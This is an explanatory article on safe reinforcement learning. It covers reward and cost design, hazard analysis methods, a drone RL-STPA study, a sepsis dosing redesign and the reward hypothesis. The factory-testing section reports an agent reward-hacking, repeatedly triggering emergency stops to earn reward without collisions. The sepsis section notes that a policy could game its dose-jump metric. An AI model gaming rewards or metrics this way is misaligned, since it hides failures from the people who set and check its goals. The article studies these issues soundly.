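# Quantifying reward and risk in safe reinforcement learning, and the limits of safety models fixed in advance

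## Hazards, risk and reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers have applied it to robots, self-driving cars, share trading and drug dosing, among other things. Because training uses only numbers, when a mistake could hurt someone, developers usually have to express the harm in numbers too, such as a penalty or a running count of dangerous moments that must stay within a limit. The study of how to do this is called safe reinforcement learning.

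Someone has to identify the possible harms, and safety engineering has the most practice at this, having long dealt with aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations. It shares some terms with machine learning, but the two fields use them differently, which can be misleading. "Risk" in a reinforcement learning paper often means only that the reward varies from one attempt to the next, while a safety engineer uses the word for the chance that somebody gets hurt. How much of the danger in a complicated application can be quantified depends largely on how well one field's terms translate into the other's.

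### Learning from a reward

In an invented example, a robot delivers parcels in an office building. It can take a 40-second route through a busy lobby or a 70-second route along a back corridor that avoids the people. The learning program that controls the robot is the agent, and everything the agent acts on is its environment. Once a second, the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation: the robot's position and speed, whether it still holds the parcel, and where the nearest people are. The agent then selects an action, such as turning or slowing down. The environment moves into a new state, partly by chance because people in the lobby move unpredictably, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that links each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In most modern systems, the policy is a neural network.

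The standard mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five elements: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $P$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ once the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$; a reward function $R(s,a,s')$; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The designer, who decides what goes into the state, therefore has to include everything about the past that matters for the future, which is not always possible in real buildings.

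The agent's task is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

The sum inside the brackets is the return of one episode, here one delivery trip, with each reward discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ for every second before it arrives. Rewards after the trip ends are zero. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages the return over all the ways a trip could go under the policy, each weighted by its probability.

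Suppose the robot earns a reward of 100 for a delivery and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A parcel that arrives through the lobby is then worth $100 \times 0.99^{40}$, or about 66.9, and one that arrives by the back corridor is worth $100 \times 0.99^{70}$, or about 49.5. Training will therefore favour the lobby, because discounting makes later deliveries worth less even though the reward itself doesn't depend on speed.

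In one common family of methods, training starts from a nearly random policy. The agent makes many trips, often in simulation, and the algorithm makes actions that preceded better-than-average returns more probable and the others less probable. The designer specifies the desired outcome and leaves the behaviour to this process, an approach Ding calls the central idea of reinforcement learning. It can also produce unwanted behaviour. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

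### Losses, hazards and acceptable risk

Safety engineers begin with the losses people want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, says a loss involves something of value to the people with a stake in the system, such as life, property, a mission, a reputation or sensitive information. (Machine-learning papers also use "loss" for the error that a training algorithm reduces, which is an unrelated meaning.) A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. In the handbook's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, because engineers can control the release. The loss is any deaths that result, which depend partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, both outside the engineers' control.

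Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, use a more everyday example. Gas under high pressure in a canister is a hazard. An accident is the harm that results when people don't control a hazard well enough, as when the pressure grows too great and the canister ruptures violently. A stronger canister lowers the risk of rupture, and a release valve that opens before any damage occurs lowers it further.

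Bragg and Habli define a hazard as any potential source of harm, so the compressed gas is a hazard whenever it is present. The *STPA Handbook* limits the word to states that the system should never enter, and it rejects "aircraft in flight" as a hazard because aircraft have to fly to serve their purpose. Under this definition, the hazard is pressure beyond what the canister's walls can hold, since being full is a canister's normal condition. The narrower definition suits reinforcement learning better because it identifies particular states that a designer can penalise or forbid. For example, it counts a robot moving fast and close to a person as a hazard, but not a robot simply moving about a building.

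ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage. For the canister, that means how often somebody stands nearby, how often canisters burst, and whether there is time to get behind a wall. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*).

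Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, rejects the conventional definition of risk, which includes the probability of failure. She instead defines risk by how strongly the controls on a system enforce its safety constraints. She argues that software does not wear out or break at random, so failure rates miss most of the ways it causes harm. The objection is reasonable for a trained policy, which is also software. But her definition does not fit easily into an expected return, as the conventional one does, because an expected return multiplies outcomes by their probabilities.

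Measuring a system cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" risk as synonyms for the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, and define safety as freedom from risk above that level. Bragg and Habli outline a safety argument with "acceptably safe" as its top claim. They point out that someone must first define the phrase by asking who the users and other affected people are and what they would accept.

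According to the same ISO/IEC guide, the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. Even in the official sense, then, safety depends on which hazards have been recognised.

### The delivery robot in both vocabularies

With both sets of terms to hand, the facts about the robot sort themselves as follows.

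| Fact about the robot | What it becomes |
|---|---|
| A parcel arrives | Reward: +100 |
| Late parcels are worth less | Discount factor: 0.99 per second |
| The robot knocks somebody over and injures them | Loss |
| The robot moves faster than walking pace within half a metre of a person | Hazard |
| The number of seconds it spends doing so | Cost: 1 for each second |
| The building's manager will accept one such second in ten trips, on average | Limit: expected cost of at most 0.1 per trip |
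| The chance of an injury on a trip, together with how bad it would be | Risk |

The hazard comes from a judgement about how people get hurt, and the cost is a cruder way of counting it. The cost is the same for a second beside a toddler as for a second beside an alert adult, and the same for a near miss from behind as for one in plain view. The limit depends on how much risk the manager decides is acceptable, so a more cautious manager would set a lower one.

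The *STPA Handbook* turns a hazard into a rule by inverting it, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". For the robot, the rule is that it must stay at least half a metre from people whenever it moves faster than walking pace. A designer can then keep the cost separate from the reward and train under the limit, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), or subtract a penalty from the reward and maximise the result. Both options require the state to include the distance to the nearest person. If the robot's sensors miss people in wheelchairs, time spent close to them adds nothing to the cost or penalty.

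### Three ways the numbers can be incomplete

Suppose that one lobby trip in a thousand ends in a collision, always at the 20-second mark, and that the back corridor is empty. The designer subtracts a penalty $w$ for a collision. The lobby's expected return is then

$$0.999 \times 66.9 - 0.001 \times 0.99^{20} \times w \approx 66.8 - 0.0008\,w$$

against 49.5 for the corridor. The two are equal when $w$ is about 21,000. With a penalty of 1,000 the lobby still wins easily, at 66.0, and the trained robot will drive through the crowd. With a penalty of 50,000 the lobby falls to about 26 and the robot goes round. The designer knew about collisions in both cases and put them into the reward. If the penalty of 1,000 does not match how bad the people in the building think a collision is, the model has a known harm with the wrong weight.

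Bragg and Habli warn that an overly protective scheme of costs and rewards may remove the benefit of using reinforcement learning, while one that is too liberal may raise the risk considerably. Discounting can also unintentionally distort a weight. If the robot works all day without a break between episodes, and somebody slips on liquid ten minutes after it leaked from a parcel, the penalty is multiplied by $0.99^{600}$, which reduces it to roughly a quarter of one per cent of its stated size.

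Other harms cannot be captured in this form, whatever weights the designer chooses. Suppose the manager holds that no saving of time justifies any added chance of killing someone. An expected return cannot express this rule. If a death carries a penalty of ten million, the lobby route still scores higher whenever the chance of a death there is below about two in a million per trip, and a larger finite penalty only lowers that threshold. Ding's definition rules out an infinite penalty, because every reward must stay within a fixed bound. An infinite penalty would also make all routes with any chance of death equally and infinitely bad, so the return could no longer rank them. A richer model can capture some harms of this kind. For example, a robot that trails the same person for twenty minutes may frighten them even though no single second of it is alarming. A reward that depends only on the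 present state and action cannot reflect this pattern until the designer adds a memory of recent encounters to the state.

A harm can also be missing from the model altogether. Suppose that on the slow route, through the back corridor, the robot waits for a lift in front of a fire door. The state doesn't include the fire door, no cost is assigned to the time spent blocking it, and the return is still 49.5, so the route is still the safe choice according to the model. The robot has not malfunctioned. This fits Leveson's account, in which software causes losses by doing what its developers intended when they worked from wrong or incomplete assumptions, or left some condition of the system or its surroundings unhandled. People may know about a harm that the model omits. Any fire officer would have spotted this one, and designers leave some dangers out on purpose. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and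 colleagues (2023) caution in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* that simplifying a real problem into a workable model can discard important factors, and they expect designers to have to pick a subset of the risks they have listed.

These cases differ in how people can discover the problem. When a collision is badly weighted, the logs still record it, so people can count collisions and change the penalty. A harm in the wrong form is at least known to the manager who cannot get it expressed. But if the model omits fire doors, a robot that has blocked one a thousand times has the same recorded rewards and costs as one that never has, and collecting more of the same data will not distinguish them. Someone has to inspect the building to find the problem. The designer can then add the fire door to the model and decide how much it should weigh and in what form.

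### The risks that researchers have modelled

To find out which harms researchers include in their models, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues searched six digital libraries for work published between January 2017 and August 2022. They kept 72 papers that built risk into a reinforcement learning method and tested it. These papers contained 178 "risk factors", about two and a half per paper. The survey describes the field as of 2023, and later work may differ.

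Of the 178 risks, 148 mainly threatened the agent itself, by stopping or hindering it. Only 10 mainly threatened other people or agents, and 20 mainly threatened the environment. Sixty-seven had no real-world severity, because they belonged to abstract exercises such as moving around a grid of squares, and 22 could be fatal. The bad consequence was immediate in 127 cases. These counts probably understate the attention to bystanders, since the scheme allows only one main target per risk, and a simulated car crash can be recorded as harm to the car.

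The mapping contains no risk with a probability below 1 per cent, but it measures that probability from the moment the agent takes the relevant action, so stepping into a hole counts as "guaranteed" however rarely the agent goes near one. It also gives no frequency for 35 risks. Even so, the fire door belongs in the empty category of risks below 1 per cent, because the chance that a fire breaks out during any one second in which the robot blocks the exit is far lower than that.

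## How hazard analysis finds dangers in a learned policy

In hazard analysis, a team goes through a system in a fixed order, writes down what could go wrong at each point, and turns the list into safety requirements. The team then relies less on luck to find dangers such as the delivery robot waiting in front of a fire door, which a person walking its route might miss. Engineers devised the main methods for machines made of separate parts, such as pumps and valves. A neural network has no parts of that kind, so researchers have had to adapt the methods or apply them to the system around the network.

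### From failed parts to unsafe commands

Fault tree analysis works backwards from one unwanted event, the "top event". NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes how the analyst looks for the immediate causes of that event, then for their causes, and stops at basic events such as a valve that sticks. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. For the delivery robot, the top event "the robot hits a person" might require that somebody steps into its path AND that the scanner OR the brakes fail.

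The main output is a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. This example has two: a person in the path plus a failed scanner, and a person in the path plus failed brakes. Suppose somebody steps into the path on one trip in ten, the scanner fails on one trip in 10,000 and the brakes fail on one in 50,000, all independently. Adding the probabilities of the two cut sets gives about 12 collisions per million trips. NASA largely gave up this kind of quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986, because a calculation early in the Apollo programme had given such a low chance of a successful mission.

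In the meantime NASA relied on methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components, the ways each can fail, and the effect of each failure on the whole system. In one of the NASA manual's examples, two amplifiers work in parallel and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In nine out of ten failures the amplifier is left "open", which does no harm while the other one works. The analyst assumes that the remaining failures, which are short circuits and some less familiar faults, cause the system to fail. The probability of a system failure from a single fault is then 2 in 10,000. FMEA considers only one fault at a time, so it misses dangerous combinations, which a fault tree can include.

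Engineers at the chemical company ICI developed hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) in the early 1960s, according to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a page of guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence. A team with experience of the plant works from a description of how it should operate, combining each variable, such as flow or pressure, with guide words. *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* lists seven: no, less, more, part of, as well as, reverse and other than. In the Ministry's worked example, a tanker refuels a ship at sea. The team combines "reverse" with "flow" and considers whether fuel could siphon back as the operator disconnects the hose, which could cause a spill and a fire. On a log sheet, the team records this cause, its consequences, the existing safeguard (a hand-operated valve) and a recommendation to fit a non-return valve.

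All three methods look for a failure or a departure from the design. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas argue that many modern accidents involve neither. In the Mars Polar Lander accident, for example, every component did what its designers had specified. The lander's legs had sensitive sensors to detect touchdown, which produced a false signal as the legs unfolded. The software responded by shutting down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs produced such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

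System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in the handbook, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts start with the losses that people want to prevent and a model of who or what controls the system. They then list unsafe commands, explain how each might come about, and write requirements that would prevent them.

### STPA applied to the delivery robot

In the first of STPA's four steps, the team names the losses and hazards. For the robot, these already include injury to a person and moving faster than walking pace within half a metre of somebody. In the second step, the team draws a control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. The building's manager, at the top, sets the permitted routes and receives incident reports. Below the manager, the policy sends speed and steering commands to the motors and receives distances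 from the scanner. Drawing the diagram can itself expose a flaw, and this one shows that the policy receives no information about where the fire doors are.

The third step is to work out how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action, which for a "stop" command might look like this:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
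| Not giving the command | The policy does not stop the robot when a person steps into its path |
| Giving the command | The policy stops the robot in front of a fire door |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | The policy begins to stop too late to slow the robot before it is within half a metre of a person |
| Ending it too soon or continuing it too long | The policy lets the robot speed off while a person is still within half a metre |

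Every entry needs a context, because a command that was always unsafe would be left out of the design. Stopping is usually cautious, so a team that considered only collisions would probably never think of it as dangerous. To fill in the second row, the team has to look for situations where it is. If somebody mentions the fire door, the team will find that no hazard on its list covers it, and the handbook advises adding one, such as "the robot obstructs an escape route". The table narrows the search, but someone who knows the building still has to identify the dangerous situation.

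Finally, the team looks for loss scenarios, the reasons an unsafe command might occur or a safe one might have no effect. The policy might fail to stop the robot because the scanner's beam passes over the head of someone in a wheelchair. Or it might issue the right command on a wet floor where the wheels slide. The first scenario leads to a requirement that the scanner detect seated people, and the second leads to a requirement about braking distance or where the robot may go.

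### Why a policy is hard to take apart

In a conventional robot, one module detects people, another plans a path and another drives the motors, and engineers can specify and test each one separately. A policy trained from end to end turns scanner readings directly into motor commands. It has no separately built person detector whose failure could be a basic event in a fault tree, and engineers can't look up failure modes for its numerical weights. The scanner and brakes can still break, so fault trees and FMEA remain useful for the hardware. They are much less useful when the policy drives towards somebody with all the hardware working.

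Leveson and Thomas list the assumptions that justify analysing a system piece by piece. Two of these assumptions are that each piece behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and that examining interactions between pairs of pieces is enough. Neither is reasonable for the weights of a neural network, because they produce each command jointly.

STPA avoids part of this difficulty because analysts can treat the whole policy as one controller and study what surrounds it. They have recently begun to apply it to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists eight hazards for such systems, including safeguards that do not match the capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. Analysts can study that hazard without knowing how the model computes its answers. The difficulty returns when they need to explain an unsafe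 command, because STPA usually does so by referring to the controller's decision rule and its internal model of the world, and nobody can read either directly from a trained network.

There are far too many possible situations for analysts to examine what the policy does in each one. If ten measurements describe the robot's surroundings and each has just 20 possible values, there are about ten trillion combinations.

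### RL-STPA and the drone

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem smaller by experimenting on the policy in selected situations. It names losses and hazards as in ordinary STPA, but replaces the control structure with subtasks, divided mainly by the mission's phases in time. Other divisions can come from experts or from groups of states in which the network's internal activity looks similar. The policy is tested one subtask at a time, but the agent still learns the whole mission under a single reward, because training the phases separately might lose useful behaviour that spans them.

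For each subtask, the analysts then look for four kinds of unsafe action: no response to a critical situation, the right kind of action in the wrong context, an action at the wrong time, and an action that is too strong or too weak. Leveson and Thomas use four slightly different types in their handbook. They count a command that is too weak as one way of giving an unsafe command, and their fourth type covers only commands that last too long or end too soon.

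To find out when such actions occur, the analysts disturb the simulation. They choose a range for each disturbance and run the policy at grid points across that range. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose disturbances that include blocking up to half of the sensor's field of view, delaying its data by up to five frames, delaying the motors by up to five time steps, and adding fog, moving obstacles or wind of up to 40 miles per hour. The analysts then look for correlations between the failures and the conditions, such as more crashes in strong wind, but these don't show what inside the network causes the failures.

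Developers can use the findings to set operational limits, such as a maximum wind speed, and to change the training. If the policy lands badly in wind, they can add a penalty for hitting the ground too fast, or a curriculum in which the wind strengthens in stages. They then test the new policy on the same subtasks and repeat the cycle until it meets the requirements.

Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and leave the parcel within half a metre of the target. They trained it for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Their published results are for obstacle avoidance. In each test episode, the drone started at a fixed distance from an obstacle and had to reach a target the same distance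 beyond it. The first three columns below give the results, and the last column shows the uncertainty that remains because there were so few episodes.

| Condition | Successes in 20 episodes | Success rate | Highest failure rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 20 | 100% | 14% |
| Wind of 2.25 m/s | 20 | 100% | 14% |
| Wind of 4.5 m/s | 19 | 95% | 22% |
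| Wind of 9 m/s | 11 | 55% | 65% |
| Wind of 18 m/s | 8 | 40% | 78% |
| Three trees, no wind | 18 | 90% | 28% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures with three trees to avoidance that was too weak. In the 9 m/s wind, the drone sometimes reacted too weakly and sometimes too strongly.

### What 20 episodes can support

A drone that never fails in 20 episodes may still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

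$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139$$

For one failure in 20, the calculation must also include the 20 ways in which a single episode could fail:

$$(1-p)^{20}+20\,p\,(1-p)^{19}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.216$$

The figures cannot show whether the failure rate differs between winds of 2.25 m/s and 4.5 m/s, because a drone with a true failure rate of 5% would complete 20 episodes without a failure more than a third of the time. The drop at 9 m/s, with nine failures against none, is much too large to be due to chance. Strong wind clearly degrades this policy, but it is much less clear where between calm air and 9 m/s performance starts to fall.

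Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. Their evidence is too weak to support this. At 4.5 m/s the drone failed in one of 20 attempts to pass an obstacle, and a single flight through a forest may pass many trees. If the drone has a 5% chance of failing at each tree, independently, it will fail on about 40% of routes past ten trees. If the chance is 22%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, it will fail on about 90% of them. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 episodes without a failure. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000.

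Running more episodes would not make the success rate a measure of safety. With one tree and no wind, the drone succeeded every time but also broke the minimum separation rule. The first hazard on the study's list is coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, so a drone that passes 10 centimetres from a trunk can complete its task without meeting its safety requirement.

Senczyszyn and colleagues responded to both problems by adding training stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. However, they left the retraining results for a future paper, so the study does not show whether these changes made the drone safer.

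### A hazard in the treatment of sepsis

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) measured a policy before and after a redesign. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. Jia and colleagues adapted other researchers' published method for learning a dosing policy from hospital records. The agent received 15 points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost 15 if the patient died, with smaller rewards along the way based on organ failure and blood lactate.

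The hazard analysis covered the whole clinical workflow. A doctor proposes a dose, then sees the policy's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through this workflow with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for information flows. Its guide words are omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. The team left out "early" because researchers were still investigating whether giving vasopressors earlier helps.

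The other words produced six hazards for vasopressors, including no drug, the wrong drug and a delayed drug. One was a sudden change between two consecutive doses, which can be dangerous even if neither dose is wrong by itself. Common vasopressors act within minutes, so a sharp drop in dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The team listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked tube and a doctor who trusts the computer too readily. Five concerned the design and training of the policy, such as patient information missing from the state or a reward that was too coarse.

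The team defined a sudden change in dose as a jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and looked for at least one such jump in each of 2,160 test patients. The doctors' recorded treatment contained one for 60 patients (3%), while the learned policy's recommendations contained one for 756 (35%). The reward included no term for sudden changes in dose, so the return alone could not have shown this difference.

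Jia and colleagues then made two changes. They added the change from the previous dose to the state, so that the policy could take it into account. They also added a term to the error that training reduces:

$$\lambda\,\max(|\Delta V|-0.75,\;0)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows as changes exceed that. After retraining, 170 patients, or 8%, had a sudden change in their recommended doses, 77.5% fewer than before.

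This is good evidence that hazard analysis can direct the redesign of a learned policy, although it covers only one hazard. The requirement was that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", and the team judged that 8% met it. The requirement didn't define "close" numerically, so someone else could disagree, since 8% is nearly three times the doctors' rate. The policy chose among five dose levels, and only a jump between zero and the highest level, with a median dose of 0.786, counted as sudden. A jump from the second-lowest level, with a median of 0.04, to the highest did not count, though at 0.746 it is nearly as large. A policy could therefore improve its score by replacing some of the counted jumps with these, with little benefit to patients. The result also comes from recommendations for patients in a database rather than a clinical trial, and Jia and colleagues present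 their analysis as preparation for one.

### Training an agent to cause collisions

In the drone study, people chose each disturbance. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, gave part of the search to a learning agent. They tested a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory and must avoid the workers there. In simulation, the agent controlled the worker, choosing a walking speed and turning rate at each step, and earned rewards for dangerous encounters. The robot used a conventional controller that predicted the worker's movements, and in some tests it also had a laser scanner that triggered an emergency stop. The tester only needs to observe how the robot reacts, so the same approach could in principle test a learned policy.

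The reward was based on a measure of risk. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds of the worker and the robot. While the robot was moving without touching the worker, the score was $e^{-d}$, where $d$ was the distance between them, so it approached 1 as they drew close. Huck and colleagues did not consider the robot at fault if the worker walked into it while it stood still or ran into it from behind.

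Some agents found a way to earn reward without causing collisions. They made the worker step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, step aside until the robot started again, and repeat this until time ran out. Each moment of closeness earned a small reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. Huck and colleagues removed it by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each episode. The new reward also cut the average running time of the tests by 19% to 61%.

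With this reward, the agent caused more collisions than random movement did in 24 of 27 comparisons. One of the collisions exposed a design flaw, a gap between the areas that the laser scanner covered. The agent had a much smaller advantage in finding different kinds of collision, which the researchers sorted into up to nine classes by features such as direction and speed. Across nine set-ups, it found more classes than random movement in four, fewer in one and the same number in the other four. No method found all nine classes in any of the six set-ups with a laser scanner, although some classes may have been impossible from a given starting position.

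### How far the search reaches

The factory tester would never have found a blocked fire door, because blocking one earned it no reward. Similar limits apply to the studies in which people chose what to test. Senczyszyn and colleagues describe RL-STPA as a way of discovering unknown hazards, but their published tests only identified when the drone flies too close to an obstacle, a hazard already on their list. Their list of losses includes injury to a person, but none of their three hazards involves a parcel falling on somebody. None of their proposed disturbances makes the parcel swing or come loose, so more runs over the same grid would not reveal that danger. They acknowledge that the method depends on experts to define the subtasks, may miss rare cases and cannot guarantee a complete list of hazards.

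Leveson and Thomas write that analysts can use STPA to identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, and that in many comparisons it produced every scenario found by the older methods and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for some of the comparisons, so the claim about them needs independent support. Leveson and Thomas also say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but such a proof would not show that analysts had found every context in which an action is unsafe, such as the fire door. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal procedure for the last step, and one of its stated goals is to let analysts check their scenarios for gaps.

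In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested how much a careful team can miss. Two groups of hospital staff in England each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the results with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common problem in the reports, which neither team had listed. The guide words "no" in HAZOP and "omission" in SHARD prompt analysts to look for this kind of failure, so a different method might have helped.

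The teams also ranked the failures they found by scoring severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplying the scores. Shebl and colleagues object that these scores only rank failures on each scale. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. A failure scored 3, 8 and 8 gets the same product, 192, as one scored 8, 3 and 8, even though the second is far more severe.

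Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams probably need sources of information besides their own knowledge and experience. The hospital teams could have learned about the omitted doses from incident reports. A robot that has never worked in a building has no such reports from it, so its analysts must rely more on people who know the building and on records from similar machines.

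## Putting benefit and harm into one reward

The simplest way to turn the results of a hazard analysis into numbers for training is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a listed harm occurs:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - w\,C$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for doing the job, and $C$ is 1 at any step where the harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ sets the size of the penalty, so this one number represents the designer's whole judgement of how bad the harm is. Because expected returns add, the agent's expected return is the expected task return minus $w$ times the expected discounted number of steps where the harm occurs.

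### The price of a collision

The delivery robot's choice between the lobby and the corridor follows a general rule. Suppose a quick route gains $g$ over a slow one but raises the chance of a collision by $p$. Leaving discounting aside, training favours the quick route as long as the weight on collisions is below $g/p$. For a gain of 1 unit and an added chance of 1 in 1,000, that threshold is 1,000.

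When a harm is rare, nobody knows $p$ very well, and a tenfold error in $p$ changes the break-even weight tenfold. The weight is 100 if the true chance is 1 in 100, and 10,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. An agent trained in simulation responds to the simulator's collision rate, which may differ from the building's. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 500 and collisions happen on 1 simulated trip in 1,000. The quick route then carries an expected penalty of half a unit and gains one unit, so the agent learns to take it. If the true chance in the lobby is 1 in 100, each trip gains one unit but does five units of expected harm by the designer's own valuation.

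Discounting also changes the break-even weight. If the gain arrives at once and the harm comes 100 steps later, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the harm to about 37% of its stated value and raises the break-even weight from 1,000 to about 2,730.

The weight given to a harm determines how much benefit can outweigh it. With a penalty of 1,000 per collision, the agent will accept one collision for anything more than 1,000 units of benefit, whether the collision is certain or small chances over many trips add up to one expected collision. A designer who leaves the harm out to avoid choosing a weight has given it a weight of zero. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes other researchers on how hard it is to put a meaningful dollar figure even on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

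An enormous collision penalty can make the robot stop delivering altogether. Suppose a delivery earns 3 units by the quick route and 2 by the slow one, and the slow route also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. The robot can instead stay in its charging dock, where it earns nothing and has no risk of hitting anyone.

| Penalty for a collision | Quick route | Slow route | Charging dock | What training favours |
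|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 | 1.995 | 0 | Quick route |
| 5,000 | −2 | 1.95 | 0 | Slow route |
| 500,000 | −497 | −3 | 0 | Charging dock |

Any penalty between about 1,010 and 200,000 makes the robot deliver parcels carefully. This wide range shrinks as the slow route gets more dangerous. If the slow route had more than two-thirds of the quick route's risk, no penalty would make the robot choose it, because sometimes taking the quick route and otherwise staying in the dock would earn more reward at the same risk. A very large penalty can also interfere with learning, because an untrained agent collides often and may learn to keep still before it discovers that deliveries earn reward.

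In a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough finite penalty makes the least harmful policy optimal. This is because there are finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in expected harm between any two of them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes work by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who choose the penalty for unsafe final states based on how much the agent's actions control where it ends up and how long it takes to get from one state to another. They aim for an optimal policy that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, which for a robot with a charging dock means staying in the dock.

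### The reward hypothesis

Finding a good weight is a practical problem, but there is also the question of whether a suitable reward always exists in principle. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that it does. According to his reward hypothesis, everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

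Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified five axioms that preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a preference between histories, which are complete records of what the agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories, such as a 999 in 1,000 chance of a quick delivery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision.

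| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | A person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Independence | A person who prefers A to B still does so when the same chance of a third outcome, C, is mixed into both |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B |
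| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step but not on the histories |

If a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), those preferences give every complete history a value, called its utility. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it causes. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it could take unlimited memory.

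The temporal axiom removes that dependence. Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility has the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is a step, $h$ is the history that follows it, and $r$ and $\gamma$ are the reward and discount factor for that step. Such a reward is called Markovian because it depends only on the latest step. The discount factor doesn't have to be the same throughout, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that constructs both $r$ and $\gamma$ from a preference that satisfies the axioms.

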